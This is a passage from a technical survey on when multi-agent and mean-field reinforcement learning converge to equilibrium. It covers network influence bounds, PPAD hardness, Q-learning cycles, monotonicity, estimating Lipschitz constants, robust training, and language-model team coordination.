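The exact change is multiplied by 0.31 per link, so it shrinks much faster than the bound, which is multiplied by 0.72. The bound counts the full 0.8 as coming from outside the neighbourhood, but half of it is the agent's influence on itself and only 0.2 crosses each link. Computing the powers of C directly would give the exact rate in this example. Even without discounting, the influence would be multiplied by only 0.38 per link.

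In the epidemic example, suppose that at each step an infected neighbour infects a healthy agent with probability β, an infected agent recovers with probability 0.3, and every agent has d neighbours. Then C_ii is 0.7 and each neighbour adds β, so the condition is dβ < 0.3. This means that an infected agent infects fewer than one neighbour, on average, before it recovers.

Qu, Lin and colleagues also tested whether influence decays with distance on 100 randomly generated networks, each a line of ten agents, and on random networks in the form of a 2 × 6 grid. They calculated the influence exactly and found exponential decay in both. Random transition probabilities tend to produce weak interactions, so these tests are weak evidence about systems designed with tightly coupled agents.

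### Policy changes across a network

The same recursion bounds the effect of lasting policy changes. If every agent more than κ links away changes its policy by a total variation distance of at most δ in each state, each step adds a new disturbance of δ outside the neighbourhood. Summing the discounted effects on agent i, which keeps its own policy, gives a change in value of at most

r̄δ(γρ)^(κ+1)/((1−γ)(1−γρ))

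Here δ is the change in each agent's policy, not the sum over all agents. With γ = 0.9, ρ = 0.8 and r̄ = 1, the bound for κ = 0 is 25.7δ. If a hundred or a million other agents each change their policy by 0.01, the learner's value changes by at most 0.26. Without using the network structure, the bound was 9.5 for a hundred opponents.

Averaging satisfies the same kind of condition. In a mean-field game with N agents, everybody is one link from everybody else, so distance does not help. However, one other agent's move changes an agent's next-state distribution by at most K_μ/N in total variation. The agent's own state and action add at most (K_s + K_a)/2 + K_μ/N. The sum over all agents is therefore at most

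K_s/2 + K_a/2 + K_μ

which is L_pop. In both settings, what matters is the total influence that an agent receives. An agent can still send out a lot of influence. A broadcaster that changes the behaviour of each of a thousand listeners by 0.1 can meet the condition, because each listener receives only 0.1 from it.

### Learning with only the neighbourhood

Exponential decay also lets each agent ignore distant agents while learning. Qu, Wierman and Li replace agent i's Q-function with a truncated one that depends only on agents within κ links, with an error of at most cρ^(κ+1). For a line of 100 agents with two states and two actions each, the full Q-table has 4¹⁰⁰ entries, while the truncated table with κ = 2 has 1,024.

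Each agent then estimates its policy gradient from the truncated Q-values of the agents within κ links. The gradient error is at most

cLᵢρ^(κ+1)/(1−γ)

where Lᵢ limits how fast the logarithms of agent i's action probabilities change with its policy parameters. As in the bound for a single learner's gradient, the extra factor of 1/(1−γ) comes from the repeated use of each value. Their algorithm finds policies that are approximately stationary points of the team's average reward, with an error that shrinks exponentially in κ.

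With κ = 0, the algorithm reduces to independent learning, and the error bound is cρ. In the line network, the bound is 2.57 and the exact largest effect is 1.68, compared with a maximum possible value of 10. Independent learners can therefore have small errors if the links are weak enough, which may partly explain their mixed record.

Discounting guarantees that influence decays somewhat with distance even when the links between agents are strong, but averaging rewards does not. On the line where every agent copies its neighbour, a change arrives undiminished from any distance. Qu, Lin and colleagues show that average-reward networks can encode the problem of colouring a graph so that neighbours differ, which is computationally intractable in general, so exponential decay cannot hold for all of them.

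## What happens when the constants are too large?

Most guarantees so far require some constant to be small, such as L_pop, d₁d₂ + d₃ or the total influence on one agent. When it is too large, there are three possibilities. First, the sufficient condition may fail even though the algorithm still converges. In the crowding game, Cui and Koeppl's theorem requires a temperature τ above 1, but the softmax loop converges whenever τ is above ½. Second, the algorithm may fail while another one works. At τ = 0.25 the loop oscillates forever, but it converges if only half of the agents respond in each round. Third, the problem may be hard, meaning that no algorithm finds an equilibrium quickly in every game of a given kind.

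### Why finding an equilibrium can be hard

Yardim, Goldman and He prove hardness for mean-field games that have Lipschitz rewards and transitions but no other helpful structure. They use PPAD, a complexity class of search problems that always have a solution. In its defining problem, End of the Line, the input is a directed graph in which every node has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, along with a node that has an arrow out but none in. The line that starts there must stop somewhere, so the graph has another end, and the task is to find one. A short program computes each node's neighbours. Following the line always finds an end, but it can take far too long because a graph whose nodes have 100-bit names can have 2¹⁰⁰ of them.

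A problem is PPAD-complete if it belongs to the class PPAD and every other problem in PPAD can be translated into it in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a power of the input's length. Computing an approximate Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is one example. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem, and finding one would make every problem in PPAD solvable in polynomial time.

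In the stationary case, the hard problem is finding the long-run population of one fixed policy. An approximate answer is enough, provided no state's share changes by more than ε/|S| in a step. The proof encodes a circuit in the transitions. Each gate sets one number between 0 and 1 from other numbers, by a weighted sum or a comparison, and the connections can form loops. Finding numbers that satisfy all the gates at once is PPAD-complete.

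The game has a base state and one state for each gate. Agents in a gate's state always return to the base, so a stationary population has at least half of its agents there. From the base, an agent moves to a gate's state with a probability equal to the gate's scaled-down output divided by the share of agents in the base. The share of agents in each gate's state therefore equals that gate's scaled output. With ten gates the scale is 1/80, so a share of 0.0075 represents an output of 0.6, and finding the stationary population gives a solution of the circuit.

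Agents in this game have no choices and no rewards, so no condition on rewards could make it easy. Its transitions are very sensitive to the population, since the probability of entering a comparison gate's state can change by up to 32/ε times the change in a share. L_pop is therefore far above 1, so the theorem does not establish that games with L_pop just above 1 are hard.

The finite-horizon result needs only two time steps, and the transitions need not depend on the population, so the difficulty comes from the rewards. One version of the proof turns any two-player game into a mean-field game. Half of the agents start in each of two states. Agents in the first half choose among the first player's actions, agents in the second half choose among the second player's, and each agent moves to a state that represents its action. Each agent then receives its action's average payoff against the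 other half. The proportions choosing each action within a half form a mixed strategy, so an equilibrium of the mean-field game gives a Nash equilibrium of the two-player game. The chase between two groups is matching pennies in this form.

Rewards in that version are linear in the population. The hardness holds only when the required accuracy ε is part of the input, so an algorithm with running time polynomial in 1/ε may still exist. When rewards are built from arithmetic, maximums and minimums, reaching an exploitability of at most ε/|S| is PPAD-complete even for some fixed ε.

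Both results hold even when an algorithm is given the whole game, so more data or better-tuned learners cannot overcome them. In a two-step game, a softmax equilibrium has an exploitability of at most 2τ log |A|. A method that converged quickly in every Lipschitz game at τ = ε/(2|S| log |A|) would solve a PPAD-complete problem, so the loop probably fails at low temperatures τ partly because the problem itself is hard. Both results concern the worst games of each size, so a particular game can have large constants and still be trivial to solve.

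### Learners that never settle

Ordinary learners can also fail in games whose equilibrium is obvious. Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras (2023), in *Asymptotic Convergence and Performance of Multi-Agent Q-learning Dynamics*, study Q-learning in games without states. Each agent keeps one Q-value per action, moves it a fraction α of the way towards the action's current expected reward, and plays the softmax policy for its Q-values. Let δ be the most that any agent's reward for any action can change when one opponent switches actions. If α is so small that a differential equation describes the learning, N agents converge to a single softmax equilibrium from any start whenever

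τ > δ(N−1)

The required temperature grows with the number of opponents if each opponent's influence δ is fixed, but it stays bounded if rewards depend only on population shares, because δ is then of order 1/N.

A direct argument gives half of this threshold. Let x_k be agent k's policy, x_k* its policy at equilibrium and d_k the ℓ1 distance between them. Under the differential equation, the total divergence Σ KL(x_k*‖x_k) changes at the rate

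Σ (x_k − x_k*) · (r_k − r_k*) − τ Σ (x_k − x_k*) · (log x_k − log x_k*)

where r_k and r_k* list agent k's expected rewards for its actions against the others' current and equilibrium policies. By Pinsker's inequality, the last sum is at least Σ d_k². In the first sum, opponent j changes each of agent k's expected rewards by at most δd_j/2. The first sum is therefore at most δ/2 times the sum of d_kd_j over all ordered pairs of agents. Because d_kd_j ≤ (d_k² + d_j²)/2, this is at most ½δ(N−1) Σ d_k². The divergence shrinks if τ > ½δ(N−1).

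In Mismatching Pennies, one test game, three agents in a circle each choose heads or tails and want to differ from the agent before them. If differing always earns 1 and matching always earns 0, δ is 1 and the theorem requires τ > 2. But learners that start near the equilibrium, where every agent picks heads or tails with equal probability, return to it whenever τ > ¼. Below ¼ they spiral outwards, like the three gradient learners whose cross-effects were more than twice their own curvature.

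In the simulations, Q-learners cycled at low temperatures and converged at higher ones, both in this game and in a three-agent version of a game due to Shapley. However, they earned less reward when they converged. With the payoffs above, agents that flip coins earn ½ each on average, while agents that cycle through deterministic choices in which two of the three differ from their predecessor earn ⅔. Average total reward also tended to fall as the temperature rose in randomly generated games with five or seven agents.

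### Networks of opponents

Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, replace N−1 with the number of opponents an agent actually plays against. Their agents sit on a network and play a two-player game with each neighbour. When every link carries the same game, with payoff matrices A and B, a sharper condition applies:

τ > ½σλ

Here σ is the spectral norm of A + Bᵀ, the largest factor by which that matrix can lengthen a vector. λ is the spectral radius of the network's adjacency matrix. If two neighbours' interests are exactly opposed, σ is zero and any positive temperature is enough. The table gives the required temperature for 15 agents in two games that resemble rock–paper–scissors, the second of which is nearly zero-sum.

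| Network | λ | Shapley game, σ = 2 | Sato game, σ = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 2 | 0.04 |
| Star | 3.7 | 3.7 | 0.07 |
| Everyone linked | 14 | 14 | 0.28 |

In the simulations, the lowest temperature at which learners settled did not depend on the number of agents when they were arranged in a ring. It rose linearly with the number of agents when all agents were linked to each other, and more slowly in a star network. At low temperatures in the Shapley game, agents' action probabilities still ranged over much of the interval from 0 to 1 in the last 2,500 rounds.

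The same paper measures the cost of exploration exactly. At a softmax equilibrium, an agent with policy x can gain

τ(log x_max − Σ x log x)

by deviating, where x_max is its largest action probability. In the crowding game with the doubled penalty and τ = 1, this gives the exploitability of 0.12 found earlier. The authors use it to lower temperatures step by step, always for the agent with the most to gain, until learning stops converging. On 500 random ring games with 15 agents, this procedure generally reduced exploitability.

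Leonte, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence and Connectivity*, let chance decide the links. If each pair of agents is linked with probability p, then with probability at least 1 − ε

λ ≤ (N−1)p + √(2(N−1)p(1−p) log(2N/ε)) + ⅔ log(2N/ε)

The first term is the expected number of neighbours. If that number stays fixed, the bound grows only logarithmically with N. For 200 agents with about ten neighbours each, λ is at most 29 with 95 per cent probability, compared with 199 when all agents are linked. The temperature must exceed this bound times σ. The printed theorem omits σ, but the lemma behind it includes it.

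In experiments with a less balanced version of the Sato game, learners with p = 0.05 settled at temperatures below 2 even with more than 150 agents. With p = 0.75, learning could fail with as few as 25. Earlier work had reported failures at low exploration with five or more agents, but in games where every agent plays every other agent. *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks* (2023) likewise found that learning could remain stable as ring networks grew, while limit cycles and chaos became common in dense networks with few agents.

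### Discrete steps and games with states

The convergence theorems above describe learning in continuous time. In matching pennies with payoffs of ±1, they guarantee convergence at any positive temperature, but learners that update in steps return to 50/50 play only if α < 2τ²/(1 + τ²), which is 0.0198 at τ = 0.1. *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, 2025) shows that three learning rules with the same continuous-time limit can behave very differently, even in symmetric games with two actions. Neural networks may widen the gap between continuous-time theory and learning in discrete steps. *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports expanding cycles for independent deep Q-learners in matching pennies.

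Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, extend the analysis to games with states. Their agents estimate values quickly and change policies slowly. Let z be the logarithm of the ratio between an action's probability and that of a reference action, and D the difference between the two Q-values. Then, up to a choice of time unit,

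dz/dt = D − τz

Without exploration, τ = 0. If γ is also 0, an agent's D depends only on the other agents' policies, so its z does not affect its own rate of change. A set of starting points can then change shape over time but keeps the same volume, so it cannot shrink to a single point. When γ > 0, an agent's policy affects its own future values, but Geng and colleagues prove that a weighted volume is still conserved. An equilibrium in which every action has positive probability therefore cannot attract all the policies around it.

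In a two-state version of matching pennies, raising γ changed the learners' paths from regular loops to motion with several overlapping rhythms, and then to chaos. Enough exploration suppressed the chaos and led the learners to a mixed equilibrium. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where defection damages the environment, an intermediate amount of exploration removed the outcome in which both agents defect. In this game, exploration affected which equilibrium the agents reached as well as whether they reached one.

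### The same size in the opposite direction

The constant σ depends partly on direction, since it is zero when agents' interests are opposed. But it is the same whether two agents want to match or to differ. Similarly, the crowding game has the same Lipschitz constant as its reverse, in which agents like company. The table tracks full responses in both games at τ = 0.25, with 60 per cent of agents starting on the left.

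| Round | Crowding | Company |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.310 | 0.690 |
| 2 | 0.821 | 0.821 |
| 3 | 0.071 | 0.929 |
| 4 | 0.969 | 0.969 |
| Long run | 0.02 and 0.98 in turn | 0.98 |

The two populations are equally far from the even split in every round, but one cycles and the other converges. The reversed game has three equilibria, with 2, 50 and 98 per cent of agents on the left. The slope at the outer two is only 0.17, so the loop is a contraction near each of them, although it is not a contraction overall.

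For the crowding game, the usual condition on direction is Lasry–Lions monotonicity. Suppose that the reward is r(s, a) + c(s, μ), so that the crowd's effect does not depend on the action. The condition is that, for any two populations,

Σ (μ(s) − μ′(s)) · (c(s, μ) − c(s, μ′)) ≤ 0

The condition requires that when agents move between states, the states they enter become, on balance, less attractive relative to those they leave. In the crowding game, c is −μ(s) and the sum is −Σ (μ(s) − μ′(s))², which is never positive. Multiplying the penalty by 1,000 makes L_μ 1,000 times larger, but the condition still holds. If agents prefer crowded states, the sum is positive for any two different populations, and in the chase it is zero.

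Strict monotonicity requires the sum to be negative for any two different populations. It is the counterpart of diagonal strict concavity for gradient learners. If it holds and transitions do not depend on the population, there can be only one equilibrium population.

### Convergence without small constants

Fictitious play converges in monotone games whatever the size of L_μ. Perrin and colleagues (2020) proved this in continuous time for finite horizons and transitions that do not depend on the population. Let μ̄ be the average of the past populations, now recording the share of agents in each state-action pair at each time step, and let b be the distribution that a best response to μ̄ produces. Write R for the list of rewards against μ̄. The average moves according to

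dμ̄/dt = (b − μ̄)/t

and its exploitability is E = (b − μ̄) · R. Since b already maximises b · R, small changes in b do not affect E, so

dE/dt = (b − μ̄) · dR/dt − (dμ̄/dt) · R = t (dμ̄/dt) · (dR/dt) − E/t

Monotonicity makes the first term on the right zero or negative, so dE/dt ≤ −E/t and E falls at least as fast as 1/t. If the weight on crowding in agents' rewards is 1,000 times as large, the exploitability caused by crowding starts 1,000 times higher and falls at the same relative rate.

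Online mirror descent, which Pérolat and colleagues (2022) applied to these games, avoids computing best responses. Each agent keeps a running total of its Q-values and plays the softmax policy for the total. Let μ* be the equilibrium distribution and μ the current one, both over state-action pairs and time steps. The KL divergence of the current policy from the equilibrium policy, weighted by how often agents visit each state at equilibrium, changes at the rate

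(μ − μ*) · (R(μ) − R(μ*)) + (μ − μ*) · R(μ*)

The first product is at most zero by monotonicity. The second is at most zero because nothing earns more against μ* than μ* itself. If the game is strictly monotone, the agents' current policies approach the equilibrium, whereas the guarantee for fictitious play applies to the average.

Both proofs evaluate different policies against the same population. They assume that a policy leads to the same distribution of states regardless of the population, which is true only if transitions do not depend on the population. This excludes the epidemic game, where the infected share determines the risk of infection. Monotonicity is not enough without this assumption. A game without rewards is trivially monotone, but it still has several stationary populations if a majority on one side attracts the other agents. The circuit game also has no rewards, and solving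 it is still PPAD-complete.

Large constants also return as a limit on the step size. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, study traffic on two routes whose costs are proportional to their load, which is a crowding game. Their agents use multiplicative weights, the discrete version of mirror descent. If x is the share on the left and the right-hand penalty is doubled, each round changes the log-odds z of going left to

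z − a(x − ⅔)

where a is the learning rate times 3, the strength of the crowding effect. The slope of this map is 1 − ax(1−x), which stays above −1 for every x if a < 8. Bielawski and colleagues prove that a population converges if all its agents' rates are below 8, even if the rates differ. When the two routes have unequal costs, sufficiently high rates produce chaos, with cycles of every length and paths that depend sensitively on the starting point.

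Even then, the average share is predictable. Summing the changes in z over n rounds shows that the average of x differs from ⅔ by at most the total change in z divided by a·n. Since z stays bounded, this difference goes to zero as n grows. The swings still raise the agents' average penalty. If everybody went left in two rounds out of three, the average share would be ⅔ but the average penalty would be 1.33, twice the equilibrium penalty. In Mismatching Pennies, by contrast, the agents gained from cycling. Forgetting old payoffs is one remedy for the chaos. *Memory loss can prevent chaos in games dynamics* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2023) studies this remedy in a similar two-route game.

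### When agents follow the crowd

Agents who like company fail the monotonicity condition, but their game is easy for another reason. Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning in Herding Mean Field Games*, define a class of games that includes it. Let J(π, μ) be the long-run average reward of policy π against population μ, and μ_π the population that π produces when everybody follows it. A game is fully herding if there is a constant c > 0 such that, for any two policies,

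J(π′, μ_π′) − J(π, μ_π) ≥ c · (J(π′, μ_π) − J(π, μ_π))

The right side contains the gain of one agent that switches from π to π′ while the others stay with π. The left side is what everybody gains if all of them switch. A change that helps one agent therefore helps the population at least c times as much when everybody adopts it. This means that selfish improvements cannot cycle, and that a policy that is best for the population is also an equilibrium.

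In the reversed crowding game, suppose the share on the left goes from x to x′. An agent that makes this change alone gains (x′ − x)(2x − 1). If the whole population makes it, each agent gains twice that plus 2(x′ − x)², so the condition holds with c = 2. In the original game, the squared term has a minus sign. Starting from an even split, one agent loses nothing by going left more often, but every agent loses if they all do, so the condition fails for every c.

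Zeng and colleagues give an algorithm that updates the policy, the value estimates and the population estimate together from a single run of experience. In fully herding games, it reaches an error of ε with on the order of 1/ε⁴ samples, up to logarithmic factors. This holds without a bonus for randomness and even if the game has several equilibria. They report that a mirror descent method for strictly monotone games needs the same order of samples but stores them in advance.

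The theory assumes that every policy has only one long-run population, but one of the paper's examples violates this assumption. Agents in the first of two states can try to move to the second, and they succeed with probability m/(1 + m), where m is the share of agents already there. Agents in the second state leave with probability 1/2. If everybody always tries to move, the long-run share in the second state can be one third, but it can also be zero, because nobody can enter an empty state.

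For other games, Zeng and colleagues subtract κ‖π − π′‖ from the right side of the condition and guarantee an error of order √κ. Every Lipschitz game that meets the paper's other assumptions has a finite κ that works, but κ grows with the Lipschitz constants. In the crowding game, κ is at least ½ if the distance between policies is measured in ℓ1, so the guaranteed error is comparable to the game's penalties and the guarantee is uninformative.

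Occupation-measure methods search over the share of agents in each state-action pair instead of over policies. They combine optimality and consistency into one minimisation problem, whose objective is zero exactly at the equilibria. This formulation needs neither a contraction nor monotonicity and allows several equilibria. Guo, Hu and Zhang (2022) guarantee convergence if the game is differentiable and the search starts close enough to a solution. Given the PPAD results, a guarantee of fast convergence from every starting point is unlikely, because the search can end in a local minimum where the objective is still positive.

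## Can the constants be estimated or enforced in practice?

Applying the theorems to a real system requires values for their constants. For a mean-field game, these are the discount factor γ, the reward constants L_μ, L_s and L_a, the transition constants K_μ, K_s and K_a, and the strength ρ or τ of the bonus for randomness. Practitioners choose γ and the bonus, and often write the reward function too. The environment determines the transition constants, and the theorems require upper bounds on them.

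A formula for the transitions can give these bounds without any data. In the epidemic game of Cui and Koeppl, a healthy agent who goes out catches the disease with probability 0.81 times the infected share, so K_μ is 0.81. Infected agents stay infected with probability 0.7, while healthy agents stay healthy if nobody is infected, so K_s is 2 × 0.7 = 1.4. If everybody else is infected, going out instead of keeping one's distance raises a healthy agent's risk from 0 to 0.81, so K_a is 2 × 0.81 = 1.62. L_pop is K_s/2 + K_a/2 + K_μ = 0.7 + 0.81 + 0.81 = 2.32, so the condition L_pop < 1 fails.

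### What samples can show

Often no formula is available, so the constants have to be estimated from a simulator or a running system. A Lipschitz constant is a maximum over all pairs of inputs, so the ratio of output change to input change measured for any one pair gives only a lower bound.

In the crowding game at τ = 0.25, the softmax loop has a Lipschitz constant of 2 and cycles. A practitioner could set the share of agents on the left to two nearby values, observe the next share for each, and divide the difference in outputs by the difference in inputs.

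| Shares tested | Estimated constant |
|---|---|
| 0.9 and 1.0 | 0.21 |
| 0.8 and 0.9 | 0.44 |
| 0.7 and 0.8 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 and 0.7 | 1.42 |
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 1.90 |

Someone who tested only shares above 0.7 would wrongly conclude that the loop is a contraction. Data from the cycle itself would suggest the same, because the population alternates between shares of 0.02 and 0.98, and near either of them a small change in the share changes the next share by only 0.17 times as much.

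Sampling noise can also push the estimate up. If each output is a share measured among 1,000 agents, the difference between two outputs near an even split has a standard deviation of about 0.02. For inputs 0.01 apart, this noise typically shifts the ratio by about 2, as much as the constant.

Testing the ratio at every distribution is impractical in larger games. With 20 states, there are about 20 million distributions whose shares are all multiples of 10 per cent, and the ratio can still peak between them. L_pop must also hold for every policy, but a learner tries only some of them.

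Accurate samples can therefore show that a condition fails, but not that it holds everywhere. They can still be used to test stability near an equilibrium. In the crowding game, damping with α = ½ brings the population close to the even split within a few rounds, and ratios measured there show that full responses would move the population away again.

### When the model is slightly wrong

A game model fitted to data is slightly wrong, so its equilibrium may differ from the real one. *Robustness and Approximation of Discrete-time Mean-field Games under Discounted Cost Criterion* (Aydın and Saldi, 2023) considers a sequence of models whose transition probabilities converge to the true ones. If the equilibrium iteration converges for every model and the true game has only one equilibrium, the models' equilibria converge to it. To guarantee that the iteration converges, the paper assumes W1 Lipschitz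 bounds and a cost that is strongly convex in the action.

The paper uses the result to justify replacing a continuous state space with a finite grid. As the grid becomes finer, the equilibrium of the finite game approaches that of the original. The paper avoids softmax policies because these shift the equilibrium even when the model is correct, and it warns that the shift may become uncontrollable when the model is wrong.

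If the loop is a contraction, the earlier argument for bounding shifts in the long-run population also bounds the error in the model's equilibrium. Let c < 1 be the loop's Lipschitz constant in the true game, and suppose one round in the model never differs from one round in the true game by more than e when both start from the same population. The model's equilibrium is then at most e/(1 − c) from the true one.

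The table applies this to a model that makes the right-hand side look 0.1 worse, in both the crowding game and the version where agents like company.

| τ | c | Bound on the shift | Shift, crowding | Shift, company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.017 | 0.050 |
| 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.024 | 0.245 |

In the crowding game, agents who move left make the left less attractive, which offsets part of the error. In the game where agents like company, those who move left attract others, so a modest error can move the equilibrium a long way when c is close to 1. If c exceeds 1, there may be several equilibria. When agents like company and τ = 0.25, even a tiny error sends a population that starts evenly split towards 98 per cent on one side.

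### Training policies to react less

Practitioners usually can't change how strongly a road network responds to traffic, but they can train agents to react less sharply. Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, do this with a method called ERNIE. For each observation, ERNIE searches for the perturbation of size at most ε that changes the policy's output most, and adds a multiple of that change to the training loss. The search takes a few gradient steps. The policy's gradient accounts for how the perturbation would change with the policy, which made training more stable than treating the perturbation as fixed.

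The theory behind the penalty uses the policy's Lipschitz constant L_π, which bounds the ℓ1 change in the action probabilities per unit of change in the observation. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and every observation is off by at most ε, the policy's value changes by at most

2L_πε/(1−γ)²

This bound, 2L_πε/(1−γ)², holds even if the environment is not smooth. It is twice the familiar bound Rδ/(1−γ)², with R = 2 and δ = L_πε/2. For L_π = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 2 at γ = 0.9, where values range from −10 to 10. At γ = 0.99 it is 200, which is uninformative because values range only from −100 to 100.

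Bukharin and colleagues also prove that smooth environments have smooth policies that are close to optimal. Their proof contains a slip, but the softmax bounds from the discussion of entropy bonuses give a stronger result. If the optimal Q-values have Lipschitz constant L_Q in the state, the softmax policy with temperature τ has Lipschitz constant L_π ≤ L_Q/τ and loses at most τ log |A|/(1−γ) in value. With two actions, L_Q = 1, γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.1, L_π is at most 10 and the loss is at most about 0.69.

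A smooth policy also makes the population more stable. The term K_a/2 in L_pop is the worst case, where agents in different states act completely differently. If their action distributions differ by at most L_π in ℓ1 distance, the term shrinks to K_aL_π/4. For K_s = 0.6, K_a = 0.4 and K_μ = 0.45, setting L_π = 0.5 lowers L_pop from 0.95 to 0.8, which reduces the largest long-run effect of a policy change of 0.1 from 0.4 to 0.1.

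Bukharin and colleagues add a second penalty for teams whose members may malfunction. It limits how much the team's Q-value can change when a few agents switch actions. The mean-field version penalizes changes in the estimated Q-values when the population distribution moves by a small Wasserstein distance. This flattens the estimates but leaves the game unchanged. In the crowding game, if it halves the slope of the estimated crowding penalties around the even split, the softmax loop converges for τ above ¼ instead of ½. But if everybody is on the left, the agents then estimate a crowding penalty of 0.75 instead of 1.

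The main experiments trained four traffic lights on a two-by-two grid and tested them with different car speeds, traffic flows, road layouts and noisy observations. Rewards were more stable with ERNIE than with the same algorithm without the penalty. Gaussian perturbations during training helped against Gaussian noise but not against changed car speeds. Across ten initialisations, the best runs were equally good with and without ERNIE, but the worst runs were better with it. The second penalty also kept rewards higher when an adversary changed a random agent's action 3 or 5 per cent of the time. In simulated particle games with noisy observations, ERNIE matched or beat the standard algorithm it built on, and the mean-field version lost reward more slowly as noise increased.

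These experiments tested trained policies under changed conditions, so they are weak evidence about whether joint learning converges. The smoothness assumption is doubtful in the traffic task because the reward falls by 1 whenever a light changes and by 0.25 for each emergency stop. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that real environments are not always smooth, but expect partial smoothness to be enough.

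### Coordinating language models

In DICE, Xie and colleagues apply equilibrium theory to teams of language models. Several ways of dividing up a task can each work if every model follows the same one, but a team that mixes them fails. A coordinator model sends a message of at most 70 tokens, three executor models answer independently, and the coordinator combines the answers. In the simpler version, DICE-PC, the executors stay frozen, and a small network learns each executor's settings, such as its sampling temperature and access to tools. DICE-FT also fine-tunes the executors.

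The target is an equilibrium in which each agent plays the softmax policy for its Q-values, with a temperature that can depend on the agent and on what it has observed. If α_min is the lowest temperature, the first criterion for a unique equilibrium is

α_min > N·C_Q/2, with C_Q = 2R_max/(1−γ)²

where N is the number of agents, R_max is the largest size of any reward and C_Q is the worst-case sensitivity of the Q-values. For two agents, rewards of up to 1 and γ = 0.99, the temperature would have to exceed 20,000, and the agents would choose almost at random.

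The second criterion is α_min > L_c. Here L_c is the smallest number for which any two joint policies π and π′ satisfy

Σ (gᵢ(π) − gᵢ(π′)) · (πᵢ − πᵢ′) ≤ L_c‖π − π′‖²

where gᵢ is agent i's gradient and the squared norm is a weighted sum of squared ℓ1 differences. This is Rosen's condition with some slack, which the entropy bonus has to cover. Xie and colleagues describe L_c = 0 as the fully cooperative case, but it is 0 in matching pennies and positive in cooperative games with several conventions.

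In the smallest example, two agents each receive 1 if both choose left, 0.7 if both choose right, and 0 otherwise. L_c is 0.425, while the first criterion requires a temperature above 2. Numerically, the equilibrium becomes unique at a temperature of about 0.26. A higher temperature makes the agents more random, so each equilibrium gives them an expected reward below 1.

| Temperature | Why this value | Payoff per agent |
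|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | Equilibrium becomes unique | 0.95 |
| 0.425 | Second criterion | 0.75 |
| 2 | First criterion | 0.43 |

A coin flip by both agents would earn 0.425, so a guarantee from the first criterion is worth almost nothing here.

### Was the condition met?

In larger tasks, L_c has no simple formula. Xie and colleagues estimated it during training in Text-Hanabi, a text version of a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. The margin α_min − L_c became positive after about 20 iterations and settled at 0.074. The default system scored 18.7, compared with 14.3 without the entropy bonus and 15.8 for agents that debated.

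This is the best evidence for the theory in a realistic task, but it does not establish that the condition held. L_c is a maximum over all pairs of policies, so an estimate from the policies met in training can be too low and make the margin look too large. L_c also includes each agent's effect on its own gradient. In the lever game at γ = 0.9, that effect alone makes L_c at least 450, even if the opponent is passive.

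The reported margins do not fit the reported temperatures either. Without the bonus, the margin was negative, which implies a positive L_c, so the margin should always be below α_min. The default temperature is 0.01 or 0.1, depending on the context, and the reported margin of 0.074 is well above the lower value. With a temperature multiplier of 0.25, the margin was 0.032, which exceeds even a quarter of the higher temperature (0.025).

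A larger margin did not guarantee better play. Multiplying the temperatures by 4 raised the margin to 0.118 but lowered the score to 15.4.

The table compares how far Xie and colleagues checked the second criterion in each experiment.

| Task | Condition α_min > L_c | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two-action game | Held above 0.425, by exact calculation | One equilibrium from about 0.26 |
| Text-Hanabi | Estimated to hold after about 20 iterations | Score of 18.7, against 14.3 without the bonus |
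| TravelPlanner, 32B models | Estimates negative at times in two of five runs | 5.4% of plans passed, against 4.3% for a fine-tuned team |
| Six reasoning and planning benchmarks | Not checked | 79.8% correct on average, against 78.5% with fixed settings |

Xie and colleagues considered estimating L_c too demanding for the large benchmarks, although they report margins for TravelPlanner. They relied instead on two KL divergences, one between successive policies and one between the current policy and the original model. Small steps keep the divergence between successive policies low in any game, whether or not its equilibrium is unique.

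With a single attempt per problem, as in the last row, the learned settings added 1.3 percentage points. The paper's headline gain of 4.3 points comes from a comparison in which DICE-PC also chose among eight attempts. Those benchmarks therefore provide little evidence that a unique equilibrium caused the gain.

The experiments of Leonardos and colleagues, Ocello and colleagues, and Cui and Koeppl also succeeded under conditions that their theorems do not cover.
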